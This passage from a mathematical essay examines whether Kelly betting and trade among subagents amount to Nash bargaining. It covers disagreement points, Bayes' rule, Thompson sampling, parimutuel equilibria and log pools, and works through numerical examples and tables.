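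A gives up some expected wealth by betting this way. Garrabrant presents the argument for staking everything on heads, which is that heads-self is 1.5 times as likely to exist as tails-self, so a dollar in its hands is worth 1.5 times as much to A, and A should give it all the money. Garrabrant replies that tails-self rightfully owns 40% of the money, and that betting everything on heads means seizing that share for the greater good.

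Ordinary bargainers do not need a theory of rightful ownership, because each of them can refuse to cooperate. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a December 2025 post by the LessWrong user MorgneticField, argues that an agent that knows who it is should still bargain because it may need the other party's willing help. Tails-self has no help to withhold, because A places the bet before either self exists, and only one of them ever will. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) cites several models in which haggling leads to the Nash outcome, but these models require either that the talks may break down at any step or that the players discount the future. Possible selves do not haggle, so those models give no support here. It seems better to read the bargain as a rule of fairness that A adopts towards the people A might turn out to be.

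The bargain also depends on the assumption that the selves value money linearly. If each self's utility is instead the logarithm of one dollar plus its wealth, and the disagreement point is still no money, the bargain becomes a stake of about $16.67. Garrabrant notices that this takes the logarithm twice, and hesitates to go that far, partly because it gives up the property that let Marge stand in for A and B.

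### When a winning dollar earns 95 cents

At fair prices, the two selves could reach the same result without any agreement if each bet its own share of the money on its own outcome. Bargaining improves on this only if betting on both sides wastes money.

Garrabrant again uses the example of a house that pays only 95 cents on each winning dollar. Separate bets now leave heads-self with 60 + 57 = 117 dollars and tails-self with 40 + 38 = 78. A single stake of $x$ on heads leaves heads-self with $100+0.95x$ and tails-self with $100-x$. Any stake from 17.89 to 22 dollars leaves at least one self better off than under separate bets and neither worse off.

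With no money as the disagreement point, the Nash bargain is again the Kelly bet:

$$x=100\left(0.6-\frac{0.4}{0.95}\right)\approx 17.89.$$

Garrabrant introduces the bargain to decide how the selves should split the gains from no longer betting on both sides. But heads-self gets 117 dollars, the same as it had before, and tails-self gets 82.11 dollars, so the whole gain of 4.11 dollars goes to tails-self.

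This follows from the frontier. Any single bet on heads satisfies $h+0.95t=195$, and with bargaining starting from zero, heads-self gets 60% of the 195, which is 117. Its separate bet paid the same amount. The house's take from the pair came out of the wasted bet on tails, so tails-self gets the saving when that bet is dropped.

To split the gain, the selves would have to treat the separate bets as their disagreement point. They would then maximise

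$$(0.95x-17)^{0.6}\,(22-x)^{0.4},$$

which gives $x\approx20.36$. Heads-self gains 2.34 dollars and tails-self gains 1.64. This is a perfectly good Nash bargain, but it is not the Kelly bet.

*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* also derives Kelly's formula by having the favoured self pay the other not to bet. The payment equals what the other would have gained by betting and winning. This works when the house takes no cut, as the essay assumes. But if a winning bet earned only 95 cents per dollar staked, heads-self would pay 38 of its 60 dollars and stake the remaining 22, and it would get the entire gain from the deal.

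| Arrangement | Stake on heads | Heads-self | Tails-self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bets | 60, with 40 on tails | 117.00 | 78.00 |
| Nash bargain, no money if talks fail | 17.89 | 117.00 | 82.11 |
| Nash bargain, separate bets if talks fail | 20.36 | 119.34 | 79.64 |
| Heads-self pays tails-self not to bet | 22.00 | 120.90 | 78.00 |
| Nash bargain, 100 dollars each if talks fail | 0 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

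The middle three rows differ very little in value. Staking 20.36 dollars instead of 17.89 lowers the geometric expectation of A's wealth by about three cents. The last row is a much bigger problem for the claim.

### What should a possible self fall back on?

When two people fail to agree on a bet, they normally don't bet, and they keep their money. In the ordinary sense, the disagreement point is what happens if there is no deal, so each self's fallback would be the 100 dollars A already has. At even odds, any bet moves money from one self to the other, and the self that stands to lose will refuse. The Nash bargain is then never to bet, even if A is 99% sure of heads. With this disagreement point, the Nash bargain therefore no longer matches the Kelly bet.

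Work on bargaining usually uses "disagreement point" in that sense. In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021), groups can learn from one another's experience with options whose payoffs are uncertain, and each group's disagreement point is the best it could do if the groups shared no information. The nearest counterpart here is the pair of separate bets, which leads to 20.36 dollars.

*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* raises a related worry about measuring from zero. Garrabrant applies the method to what the essays call natural features of the world, such as dollars, which have an obvious zero and cannot go below it. But an agent that acts over time already has some dollars and can lose them, so if it holds $100, zero is a less obvious point to measure from.

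I think the best reply for Garrabrant's defender is that keeping the 100 dollars is already a way of dividing the money between the selves.

Not betting gives them equal amounts, although tails-self has only a 40% claim. Treating it as the default lets an unlikely self veto a bet that nearly every version of A would welcome. A possible self owns nothing until A decides what to leave it, so its starting point is nothing. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* accepts at least that, for someone who chooses before learning who they will be, the natural zero is that nobody gets anything.

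Separate bets also make a poor fallback, as an example with worse odds shows. Suppose a winning dollar earns only 50 cents. Betting on heads then loses an average of ten cents per dollar, so a Kelly bettor stays out. Separate bets would leave the selves with 90 dollars after heads or 60 after tails. If they bargain with those amounts as the fallback, they stake 16 dollars on heads and end up with 108 or 84, an expected loss of 1.60 dollars. Heads-self gets this bad bet only because its fallback is so much better than tails-self's. Yet neither would want to carry out the separate bets.

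Bargaining theory has a way to avoid this. The solution in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) subtracts what each party gets from disagreement, but treats what parties could secure by walking out as a floor, which changes the bargain only when it binds. If doing nothing is worth zero and the separate bets are what the selves could secure by walking out, the Kelly bet is still the solution at both payouts. At 95 cents it gives heads-self exactly its floor of 117 dollars and tails-self more than its floor of 78. At 50 cents both selves keep 100 dollars, which is above either floor.

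Zero is sufficient for the result but not necessary. At even odds, with fallbacks $d_h$ and $d_t$, heads-self gets

$$d_h+0.6\,(200-d_h-d_t),$$

and this equals 120 whenever $d_h$ and $d_t$ are in the ratio 6 to 4. Fallbacks of 60 and 40 dollars would do just as well. Equal fallbacks above zero would not. If A owes 30 dollars in rent however the coin lands, and each self counts only what is left after the rent, the bargain is a stake of 14 dollars. If A has another 100 dollars in a bank account that the selves also count, the stake rises to 40. Even someone who accepts zero has to decide which money to count.

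A Kelly bet is exactly a Nash bargain with a disagreement point of zero, but the choice of zero rests on a judgement about what A owes to its possible selves. The case for using zero rather than the payoffs from separate bets is strong. The case for using zero rather than the payoff from simply keeping the money depends on the claim about ownership, and bargaining theory gives no reason to accept that claim to a person who finds it strange.

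### Dividing probability instead of money

When the parties bargain over anything they can divide, each gets a share equal to its weight. Probability can be divided, which is why Garrabrant's limiting procedure, which requires the evidence to get a probability of at least $b$ and lets $b$ approach 1, ends in Bayes' rule.

Suppose an agent learns that the truth lies in some set $X$. Give each possibility $w$ a bargaining weight equal to its old probability $P_0(w)$, and let it want as large a new probability $P(w)$ as it can get, with zero as its fallback. When $b$ is larger than the old total $P_0(X)$, the best choice gives the possibilities in $X$ exactly $b$ between them, since any more would move the shares still further from the weights. There are then two fixed totals to divide, $b$ inside $X$ and $1-b$ outside:

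$$P(w)=\begin{cases} b\,\dfrac{P_0(w)}{P_0(X)} & \text{if } w \text{ is in } X,\\[2ex] (1-b)\,\dfrac{P_0(w)}{1-P_0(X)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

As $b$ approaches 1, the second line goes to zero and the first becomes $P_0(w)/P_0(X)$, which is Bayes' rule.

Garrabrant admits that this is a roundabout way to define something simple, but it shows what goes wrong with an ordinary average. An agent that maximised the expected probability it gave to the truth would give all its probability to the most likely possibility, so A would become certain of heads. If A then split heads into "heads and rain tomorrow" and "heads and no rain", at 30% each, tails would be the most likely possibility at 40%, and A would become certain of tails. With the geometric average, the two kinds of heads still add up to 60% after the split.

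The method also handles information that does not simply rule possibilities out. Suppose someone gives rain a 30% chance, a late train 50% and both together 25%, then learns that the weather and the trains are independent. No set of possibilities corresponds to that discovery, so Bayes' rule for events does not apply. They can still use the bargaining form, by maximising the same geometric expectation among distributions in which the two events are independent. This keeps rain at 30% and a late train at 50%, and lowers the chance of both to 15%.

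### When A cannot split the stake

Suppose the house accepts only bets of A's whole 100 dollars, but A can still randomise. If A bets on heads with probability $a$, heads-self expects $200a$ dollars and tails-self expects $200(1-a)$. They are dividing a fixed total again, so A should bet on heads with probability 60% and tails with probability 40%.

Choosing each option with the probability that it is best is called Thompson sampling. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025) describes it as one of the most widely used and studied methods for bandit problems, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, such as slot machines. To derive it in general, suppose each option has an advocate who wants only that option chosen. The advocate's weight is the probability that its option is best, and its fallback is zero. Since the options' chances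 of being chosen sum to one, the Nash bargain gives each option a chance equal to its advocate's weight.

*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* describes Kelly betting as Thompson sampling carried out in parallel. Thompson sampling stakes all the money on one randomly chosen outcome, while Kelly betting divides the money among the outcomes in proportion to the same probabilities. The selves get the same amounts in expectation under either method, 120 and 80 dollars. But A's own prospects are very different, because staking everything at random carries a 48% chance of losing it all, while Kelly betting always leaves A with at least 80 dollars.

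The bargain ignores this difference because it takes an ordinary average over A's randomising and a geometric average only across the selves. An agent that maximised the expected logarithm of its final wealth would average both kinds of chance geometrically. Given the option, it would decline an all-or-nothing bet. The identity between the Kelly bet and the bargain therefore also needs a stake that A can divide. (A strict preference for randomising over either sure option also breaks the independence axiom of expected utility theory.)

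The result also depends on what counts as a party. A is certain that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Ordinary Thompson sampling counts each theory of the coin as a party, and A has only one theory, which favours heads, so A would bet on heads every time. The 60–40 split appears only if each outcome counts as a party. Marge would bet on heads half the time if the parties are her two theories, and 35% of the time if they are the two outcomes. Garrabrant calls the line between arithmetic and geometric averaging the AM-GM boundary, and says that where to draw it depends on context.

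A reader gave Garrabrant an example that shows how much this can matter. A suitcase has a six-digit lock, and a correct guess is worth 10 units, a wrong guess 1 and passing 9. Someone with no idea of the combination should obviously pass. Thompson sampling never does, because passing is not the best action under any combination. If the million possible selves bargained over the units themselves, with zero as their fallback, they would all agree to pass. They go wrong only when each cares solely about whether its favourite action is chosen. Garrabrant defends that odd preference on the grounds that it turns everything into probabilities, which gives the fallback a reasonably principled zero. Bargaining directly over rewards would again require deciding where to set the zero.

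Thompson sampling has an advantage in learning. Garrabrant imagines a false theory on which a certain action gets you eaten by wolves. If an agent that maximises expected reward finds the theory plausible enough, it never takes the action, so it never discovers that the theory is false. A Thompson sampler occasionally takes the action, finds no wolves and lowers the theory's weight. It experiments less as the remaining theories come to agree.

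The bargain explains why the choice probabilities match the weights, but not why matching them leads to good learning, because it concerns a single choice and takes the weights as given. Qu and colleagues wrote that it had remained a mystery how Thompson sampling balances trying new options against using familiar ones, and then offered their own explanation.

### Bargains between groups

Marge could replace A and B in the market because the betting rule gave the same result however the bettors were grouped. Nash bargaining has a similar property under stricter conditions.

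Suppose two couples have 100 dollars to share, everyone has equal weight, and nobody gets anything if talks fail. In a single bargain among all four, each person gets 25 dollars. Now let the couples bargain with each other, and score each couple by the geometric mean of what its members get. Multiplying the two scores gives

$$\sqrt{u_1u_2}\times\sqrt{u_3u_4}=\sqrt{u_1u_2u_3u_4},$$

which is largest exactly when the four-person product is largest. The same works for unequal weights if each group's weight is the sum of its members' weights and each member's exponent inside the group is its share of that sum. The exponents multiply back to the original ones.

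Next, suppose the members of the first couple can each earn 20 dollars by working together, although either of them alone would earn nothing. If the couples fail to agree, the first couple falls back on a score of 20 and the second on a score of zero. Bargaining between the couples now gives 35 dollars to each member of the first and 15 to each member of the second. A single bargain among all four people, each starting from what they could get alone, still gives everyone 25.

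Writing $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the couples' scores and $D_1$ and $D_2$ for their fallbacks, the product of their gains is

$$(s_1-D_1)(s_2-D_2)=s_1s_2-D_1s_2-D_2s_1+D_1D_2.$$

The first term matches a bargain among all the members and the last is a constant, but the two in the middle change the outcome. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* finds these cross terms when whole societies bargain, and concludes that bargaining between groups does not reproduce one bargain among everyone. The cross terms vanish when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are zero, which requires at least one member of each group to gain nothing from belonging to it.

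Individual fallbacks do no harm by themselves. If everyone's gain is measured from what that person could get alone, and a failure between groups leaves everyone alone, the products nest as before. Nesting is guaranteed when all the fallbacks are zero on that scale, those of the groups included. (With other fallbacks the answers can still coincide by luck.)

This problem does not arise within a group. If what everyone outside the group gets is held fixed, the Nash product for all the parties is a constant times the Nash product for the group, so a Nash bargain among everyone includes a Nash bargain within each group. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* calls this property multilateral stability. The Nash solution is the only one that satisfies it together with efficiency, equal treatment and independence from the units of utility.

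The choice of weights can also make bargaining in nested groups give a different result from a single bargain among everyone. In *A group bargaining solution*, Chae and Heidhues (2004) apply Nash's solution within and between groups and find that a person can do worse by bargaining as part of a group than alone, which they call the joint-bargaining paradox. If three people split 90 dollars equally, each gets 30. If two of them form a group that has the same weight as the third person, the third person gets 45 and the partners get 22.50 each.

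*A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2007) writes the same solution as a single Nash product in which each member's exponent is one divided by the size of their group. It also proves that five other solutions from the theory of games with groups reduce to this one in bargaining problems. In those problems no group can achieve anything until everyone agrees, so there is no group fallback to subtract. Groups still change the outcome because each person's weight depends on the size of their group.

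Vohra and Ray would treat the first couple's 20 dollars as a minimum here as well. Since 25 is more than 20, everyone would get 25 and the boundary between the couples would not matter. It would matter if the first couple could earn 30 dollars each, because an equal split would then give both of them a reason to leave. Subagents that have learned to work well together are in a similar position. The more they can achieve without the rest of the mind, the more the bargain depends on whether they negotiate as a group.

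## Does trade among subagents give the same result as bargaining among them?

Unlike A's possible selves, A and B don't share beliefs or money. The remaining claim is that if A and B each trade for their own benefit, they reach the same outcome as they would by Nash bargaining. Economists have known since 1959 of a market where this is true, but its traders are not Kelly bettors.

### Betting at the racetrack

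In parimutuel betting, which many racetracks use, the stakes go into a pot, and the people who backed the winner share it in proportion to what they staked. The odds depend on how much money is on each horse, so they keep changing until the race begins. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale asked where the odds would settle if every bettor had a fixed budget, stuck to their own beliefs and wanted the highest expected winnings. Freeman and Pennock, in *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism*, describe these odds by imagining that each bettor has a proxy, who keeps moving the bettor's money to whichever outcome has the best expected payoff per dollar. The odds are in parimutuel equilibrium when no proxy could do better by moving money.

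With A and B this happens immediately. A puts all $100 on heads and B puts all $100 on tails. Half the pot is on each side, so a ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 50 cents. A expects a dollar bet on heads to return $1.20 and a dollar bet on tails to return 80 cents. B expects 20 cents from heads and $1.80 from tails. Neither wants to switch, and whoever bet on the correct side takes all $200.

Now let $w_i$ be bettor $i$'s budget in dollars, $p_{ij}$ the probability that $i$ gives to outcome $j$, and $x_{ij}$ the number of tickets on $j$ that $i$ holds. Eisenberg and Gale proved that the bettors' holdings in equilibrium are the ones that maximise

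$$\sum_i w_i\ln\Bigl(\sum_j p_{ij}x_{ij}\Bigr),$$

given that the tickets on each outcome cannot pay out more than the pot. The inner sum is what bettor $i$ expects to win. Maximising this expression is the same as maximising the product of the bettors' expected winnings, each raised to the power of that bettor's budget. It is therefore a Nash product in which budgets serve as bargaining weights and the disagreement point is zero. *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) calls this quantity, with the exponents rescaled to sum to one, the Nash welfare of the market.

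In the example, A expects to win 120 dollars and B expects to win 180, a product of 21,600. The product would fall to 20,634 if A gave B ten of its heads tickets, and to 21,204 if B gave A ten of its tails tickets.

### Where the prices come from

Maximising Eisenberg and Gale's expression produces prices, even though the expression contains none. Giving bettor $i$ one more ticket on outcome $j$ would raise the sum by about $w_ip_{ij}/E_i$, where $E_i$ is bettor $i$'s expected winnings. At the best division, everyone who holds tickets on $j$ must have the highest value of $w_ip_{ij}/E_i$, since otherwise moving a ticket to someone else would raise the sum. All the holders therefore have the same value, $\pi_j$, which is the price of a ticket on $j$.

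$\pi_j$ is called the multiplier on the constraint, and it measures how much the maximum would rise if the limit on tickets were one ticket higher. For heads tickets, A's number is 100 × 0.6/120 = 0.50 and B's is 100 × 0.1/180, or about 0.06. For tails tickets, B's number is 0.50 and A's is 0.33. Both multipliers are 0.50, the same as the prices at the racetrack.

To see why multipliers act as prices, rearrange the condition for the tickets that bettor $i$ holds:

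$$\frac{p_{ij}}{\pi_j}=\frac{E_i}{w_i}.$$

The left-hand side is the expected return on a dollar spent on outcome $j$. It is the same for every outcome the bettor holds and no higher for any other, so the bettor's holdings maximise their expected winnings at these prices. Multiplying both sides by $\pi_jx_{ij}$ and adding over the outcomes gives $\sum_j\pi_jx_{ij}=w_i$, so each bettor also spends exactly their budget.

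The logarithm makes the cost of each subagent's tickets match its budget. Maximising the plain sum of expected winnings would still give A the heads tickets and B the tails tickets, but the heads and tails prices would be in the ratio 0.6 to 0.9. A's tickets would then cost 80 dollars and B's would cost 120.

*Equilibrium in Prediction Markets with Buyers and Sellers* (Agrawal, Megiddo and Armbruster, 2009) goes through this derivation and shows that the equilibrium prices stay the same if bettors may also sell tickets. The prices and each bettor's expected winnings are unique, though different holdings can sometimes produce them. *Matching Markets* (2021) proves this uniqueness for this kind of market in general.

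Bettors can reach the odds of a Nash bargain without negotiating and without anyone solving the maximisation problem. *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities*, by Brown and Lin, models bettors drawn at random from a large population who bet one at a time. Each looks at the current odds, which are all they need to know about the other bettors, and puts a dollar on the horse with the best expected payoff. With probability one, the shares of money on the horses converge to Eisenberg and Gale's equilibrium, which has the same odds as the Nash bargain.

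### Other goods, and a rule that breaks the match

The theorem holds for any goods that the parties can divide and value in proportion to the amount, including goods that aren't bets. *Combinatorial Algorithms for Matching Markets via Nash Bargaining* (Panageas, Tröbst and Vazirani, 2021) states it in this form for parties with equal budgets, then shows that trade and bargaining can give different results if each party must receive the same total quantity of goods.

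Suppose two subagents with equal budgets share two evenings, one when the person is fresh and one when they are tired. The first subagent values the fresh evening at 1 and the tired one at 0. The second values them at 1 and 0.5. With no further rule, trade and bargaining both give the first subagent three-quarters of the fresh evening, and the second gets the remaining quarter and all of the tired evening. Each subagent's payoff is 0.75.

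Now suppose each subagent must get exactly one evening's worth of time. Both want the fresh evening and can buy the same amount of it, so trade gives each of them half of each evening. The Nash bargain gives the whole fresh evening to the first subagent and the tired one to the second, because the first has no use for the tired evening. The first and second subagents get payoffs of 0.5 and 0.75 under trade, and 1 and 0.5 under the bargain.

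Under the bargain, the second subagent would prefer the other's evening to its own. Panageas and colleagues point out that the market avoids this kind of envy, but that its equilibrium is intractable to compute in general, even approximately, whereas there are efficient algorithms for the Nash bargain. A mind with rules about how much time each subagent must get would have to choose between avoiding this envy and using a method it can compute efficiently.

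### What the racetrack does to beliefs

The parimutuel market handles A and B's disagreement about the coin poorly. After a single heads, B permanently loses all its wealth, whereas Bayes' rule would have left B with one-seventh of the weight.

The parimutuel price is not very informative either. As long as A bets on heads and B on tails, the price of heads is A's share of the money. If A became 99% sure of heads, the parimutuel price would stay at 50 cents, while the Kelly price would rise from 35 cents to 54.5 cents.

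*Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) gives the price for $n$ bettors with equal budgets and two outcomes. It is the median of their $n$ beliefs and the $n-1$ numbers $1/n,2/n,\dots,(n-1)/n$. For A and B it is the median of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, so the price is 50 cents. If A thought heads had a 40% chance instead, the price would be 40 cents, even if B moved from 10% to 1%. Eisenberg and Gale had already noticed that some bettors' beliefs can have no effect on the odds, and regarded this as a defect.

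With three equally rich bettors who give heads 10%, 20% and 30%, the price is 30 cents. At 20 cents, the most optimistic bettor could buy far more heads tickets than the others could match with tails tickets. *Condorcet Markets* gives the general rule that the share of bettors whose probability for heads is at or above the price must equal the price, though bettors whose belief exactly matches the price can make the two differ. Storkey (2011), in *Machine Learning Markets*, describes the price as the weighted median of the beliefs, but the median of these three beliefs is 20%.

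In a large crowd, the gap between the price and the average belief can be modest. Suppose bettors' probabilities for a favourite range from 0 to 1, and the number of bettors holding each probability is proportional to it. Their average is 66.7%, but the price settles at 61.8 cents, where 61.8% of bettors hold a probability above 61.8%. Brown and Lin prove that for a two-horse race and a standard family of belief distributions, the favourite's price is always below the average belief. They suggest this could partly explain why real bettors put too little on favourites and too much on outsiders. Freeman and Pennock note that racetrack odds still forecast winners well in practice. The defects probably matter more for a mind with a few subagents than for a racetrack with thousands of bettors.

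Grouping also works less well than it did for Kelly bettors. Freeman and Pennock prove that splitting a parimutuel bettor into several with the same belief changes nothing. But no single bettor like Marge can stand in for A and B when each stakes everything on the side it prefers.

### Where the logarithm goes

A Kelly market also maximises a weighted sum of logarithms, but a different one:

$$\sum_i w_i\sum_j p_{ij}\ln x_{ij}.$$

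Each outcome can be treated separately, because no term involves more than one outcome. For heads, the problem is to divide 200 dollars between A and B to maximise $60\ln x_A+10\ln x_B$. The maximum comes from dividing the total in proportion to the weights, so A gets 171.43 dollars and B gets 28.57, the same split that Bayes' rule gives. The multiplier on heads tickets is 60/171.43 = 0.35, which is the Kelly price.

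The Kelly sum differs from Eisenberg and Gale's only in taking the expected logarithm of each bettor's winnings instead of the logarithm of the expected winnings. A bettor who cares only about expected winnings will accept having no money after tails in exchange for enough money after heads, so A gives up all its tails tickets to hold more heads tickets. A Kelly bettor would not accept this for any amount, unless tails is impossible.

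In the Kelly market, A and B each have expected winnings of about 127.47 dollars. The product is about 16,249, well below the parimutuel market's 21,600, so the Kelly outcome is not the Nash bargain between A and B over expected winnings. A would prefer the Kelly market, because in the parimutuel market it expects only 120 dollars and pays 50 cents rather than 35 for a heads ticket. B does much better in the parimutuel market, where it expects 180 dollars.

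The two sums agree when every party is certain of a single outcome, because with nothing to average over, it doesn't matter whether the logarithm is taken before or after averaging. Possible selves meet this condition, since heads-self cares only about its wealth after heads. If A's heads-self has 60 dollars and its tails-self has 40, and they bet against each other, the price of heads is 60 cents whether they are Kelly bettors or maximise expected winnings. When the house takes no cut, the bargain inside A is a special case of Eisenberg and Gale's theorem.

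We can do the same with A and B together. We split A's money between a heads-self with 60 dollars and a tails-self with 40, and B's between a heads-self with 10 and a tails-self with 90. All four then bet at the racetrack, putting 70 dollars on heads and 130 on tails, so the price of heads is 35 cents. If the coin lands heads, the two heads-selves share the 200 dollars in the ratio 60 to 10. A's gets 171.43 dollars and B's gets 28.57, the same amounts as in the Kelly market.

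Kelly trade between A and B is therefore a Nash bargain, but among four possible selves rather than between A and B. The selves have weights of 0.30, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.45, and each gets no money if they fail to agree.

Whether this is the right version of bargaining for a theory of subagents depends on who the parties should be. B's heads-self has only 5% of the weight and exists only if B was badly wrong, but its claim on the money stops B from betting everything on tails. If B valued money in proportion to the amount and negotiated for itself, it would leave its heads-self with nothing.

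### Attitudes to risk and kinds of average

The bettors at the racetrack have the same beliefs and the same money as those in the Kelly market. They differ only in their attitude to risk, and this changes the group's probability of heads. Storkey derives the price for three attitudes to risk, and the third leads to the log pool.

Bettors of this third kind have exponential utility, meaning that they value an amount of money $y$ at $-e^{-cy}$. The larger $c$ is, the more they dislike risk, and $1/c$ is known as their risk tolerance. Such a bettor accepts or refuses a given gamble regardless of how rich they are. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, work out that a bettor who gives heads probability $p$ will buy

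$$\frac1c\,\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-m}{m}\right)$$

heads tickets at price $m$, where a negative number means selling. The bettor compares their own odds with the market's and trades in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio.

In equilibrium the purchases and sales must cancel. This makes the logarithm of the market's odds a weighted average of the logarithms of the bettors' odds, with weights proportional to risk tolerance, and the price is therefore the log pool. A's odds for heads are 1.5 to 1 and B's are 1 to 9. If they are equally tolerant of risk, the market's odds are

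$$\sqrt{1.5\times\tfrac19}\approx0.41,$$

and the price of heads is about 29 cents. It is lower than the Kelly price because the log pool gives more influence to beliefs close to 0 or 1, and B's 10% is further from 50% than A's 60% is.

People who combine expert forecasts with a log pool have to decide how much weight each expert deserves. Pennock and Wellman suggest interpreting these weights as risk tolerance, since someone confident in a forecast may be willing to stake more on it. But a bettor could also tolerate risk by temperament. If A were twice as tolerant as B, the price would rise to about 39 cents, whether or not A knew anything about coins.

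The formula is simple because how much money A and B have does not affect what they want to buy, but this also stops the market from learning. Suppose each has a risk tolerance of 50 dollars. A buys 65 heads tickets from B, and after heads A has 146.20 dollars and B has 53.80. They make the same trade at the same price for the next flip. A gets richer with every heads, but its influence on the price never grows. After three heads in a row B is in debt, which exponential utility allows, and it still makes the same trade.

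Lee and colleagues derive their log pool by looking for the best distribution for the group, without trading. Trade can produce the same pool. But if it does so because the subagents have exponential utility, winning bets doesn't give a subagent more influence, so the better forecasters never come to dominate. This is a serious problem for a theory that relies on markets to shift influence towards accurate subagents.

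Many prediction markets have an automated trader that quotes prices by a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule. According to *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022), the rule is equivalent to pricing with exponential utility, and the price after a trade is closely related to a log pool.

*Condorcet Markets* moves Kelly bettors in the same direction by taxing their winnings so steeply that large wins are worth little more than small ones. As the tax grows, the price ends up on the same side of 50 cents as the equal-weight log pool. In one of the paper's examples, five equally rich bettors give an event probabilities of 90%, 60%, 40%, 40% and 30%. The price is 40 cents if they maximise expected winnings and 52 cents if they are Kelly bettors, so their attitude to risk determines whether the market treats the event as likely or unlikely. The log pool is about 55%.

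The averages can differ even more with three outcomes. Chambers and colleagues consider two people with equal budgets. One gives the three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 1/2 and 1/2.

| Way of combining the two beliefs | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parimutuel price | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Kelly price (linear pool) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
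| Log pool | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The log pool gives each person a veto, since any outcome that either considers impossible gets zero probability. The parimutuel price of the second outcome is no higher for being the only one that both consider possible.

Chambers and colleagues use the example to show that parimutuel prices can be a bad guide for a group that has to act together. Suppose the two people share one fund, value it logarithmically and must divide it among the three outcomes. Both would rather divide it by the Kelly prices than by the parimutuel prices. The parimutuel outcome cannot be improved on when each person holds their own tickets and cares about expected winnings, but that result does not apply to a shared fund. Subagents that share one body are often like people sharing a fund, because the agent can carry out only one plan.

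### Can the Nash product use geometric expectations?

There is a shorter way to make Kelly trade look like a bargain between A and B, without dividing them into selves. Write $G_i$ for the geometric expectation of bettor $i$'s wealth, worked out from $i$'s own beliefs. The Kelly sum is then the logarithm of

$$\prod_i G_i^{\,w_i},$$

which has the form of a Nash product with zero as the disagreement point. In the Kelly market, A's geometric expectation is 113.79 dollars and B's is 118.25, and no other division of the tickets gives a larger product. (At the racetrack both are zero, since each could lose everything.)

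The algebra is correct, but Nash's conditions do not justify measuring a party's payoff by its geometric expectation. His utilities are expected utilities, so the value of a lottery between two deals must be the average of their values, weighted by probability. Suppose a separate fair coin decides whether A gets 100 dollars or 400. The average is 250 dollars, but the geometric expectation is 200. Nash's proof uses a lottery that gives a small chance of one deal and otherwise gives another. It assumes that the payoffs move along a straight line as that chance grows, but geometric expectations fall below the line.

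Measuring utility by geometric expectation instead of expected logarithm can change the Nash bargain, even though both rank all gambles in the same order. Each party can change the zero and the unit of its utility scale without affecting the bargain. But geometric expectation is the exponential of expected logarithm, and taking an exponential can alter which deal has the largest product of gains. For a Kelly bettor, the measure that fits Nash's conditions is expected log wealth. On that scale, having no money is worth minus infinity, so it cannot serve as the disagreement point.

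A defender could impose Nash's conditions directly on geometric expectations. A and B can divide their tickets as finely as they like, so the pairs of geometric expectations they can reach still form a convex set. The mathematics requires only this, so Nash's conditions still lead to maximizing the product.

However, the conditions would need a new defence, because Nash could treat the unit of someone's utility as arbitrary, while a geometric expectation is an amount of money, with a fixed zero and unit. The defender would have to explain directly why maximising the product of these amounts is fair. This may be possible, and Garrabrant's preference for natural quantities such as dollars suggests one way to start, but the result would be a new theory of fair division that uses Nash's formula.

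### Bargaining from what each already has

Suppose instead that we apply Nash's conditions unchanged. A and B are Kelly bettors, so each one's utility is its expected log wealth. If they reach no agreement, each keeps its 100 dollars. They have equal bargaining weights.

Every efficient deal between two Kelly bettors is a Kelly market with some division of the starting wealth, so the only thing left to settle is A's share, $\lambda$. Write $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the two parties' gains in expected log wealth over keeping their money. The product $g_Ag_B$ is largest when

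$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}=\frac{g_B}{g_A}.$$

With equal shares, the left-hand side is 1. A's gain from the Kelly market is 0.129 and B's is 0.168, so the right-hand side is about 1.30. The two sides are equal when A's share is raised to about $\lambda=0.511$, where A gains 0.145 and B gains 0.151.

In effect, B pays A about $2.20 and they then trade as Kelly bettors. The price of heads is 35.5 cents instead of 35, and after heads A is 6.27 times as rich as B instead of 6 times. The difference is small here but systematic, because B gains more from the trade than A does, so A can ask for something extra in return for agreeing to it. In a competitive market no trader can do this, because each takes the price as given.

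The match is exact if both gain equally, as they would if A gave heads a 60% probability and B gave it 40%. If A gave heads a 50% probability and B gave it 1%, A's share would rise to about 0.53.

For bettors who care only about expected winnings, the effect is much larger. At the racetrack, A's expected gain over keeping its money is 20 dollars, and B's is 80. If they bargain with their own money as the fallback, A gets all the heads tickets and 19.44 of the 200 tails tickets. The expected gains are then 27.78 dollars for A and 62.50 for B.

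*Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game* (2010) shows that a market can reproduce this kind of bargain if its budgets are flexible, meaning that they depend on the prices. In the example, A would need a budget of 127.78 dollars and B would need 72.22, and the price of heads would be 60 cents. If A and B agreed about the coin, neither could gain from betting. *Concave Generalized Flows with Applications to Market Equilibria* (2011) notes that suitable prices may not exist in that case.

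Here are the outcomes in dollars for A and B under each arrangement. In both bargains, each keeps its 100 dollars if they don't agree.

| Arrangement | Price of heads | A and B after heads | A and B after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parimutuel market | 0.50 | 200.00 and 0 | 0 and 200.00 |
| Nash bargain over expected winnings | 0.60 | 200.00 and 0 | 19.44 and 180.56 |
| Kelly market | 0.35 | 171.43 and 28.57 | 61.54 and 138.46 |
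| Nash bargain over expected log wealth | 0.355 | 172.49 and 27.51 | 63.43 and 136.57 |
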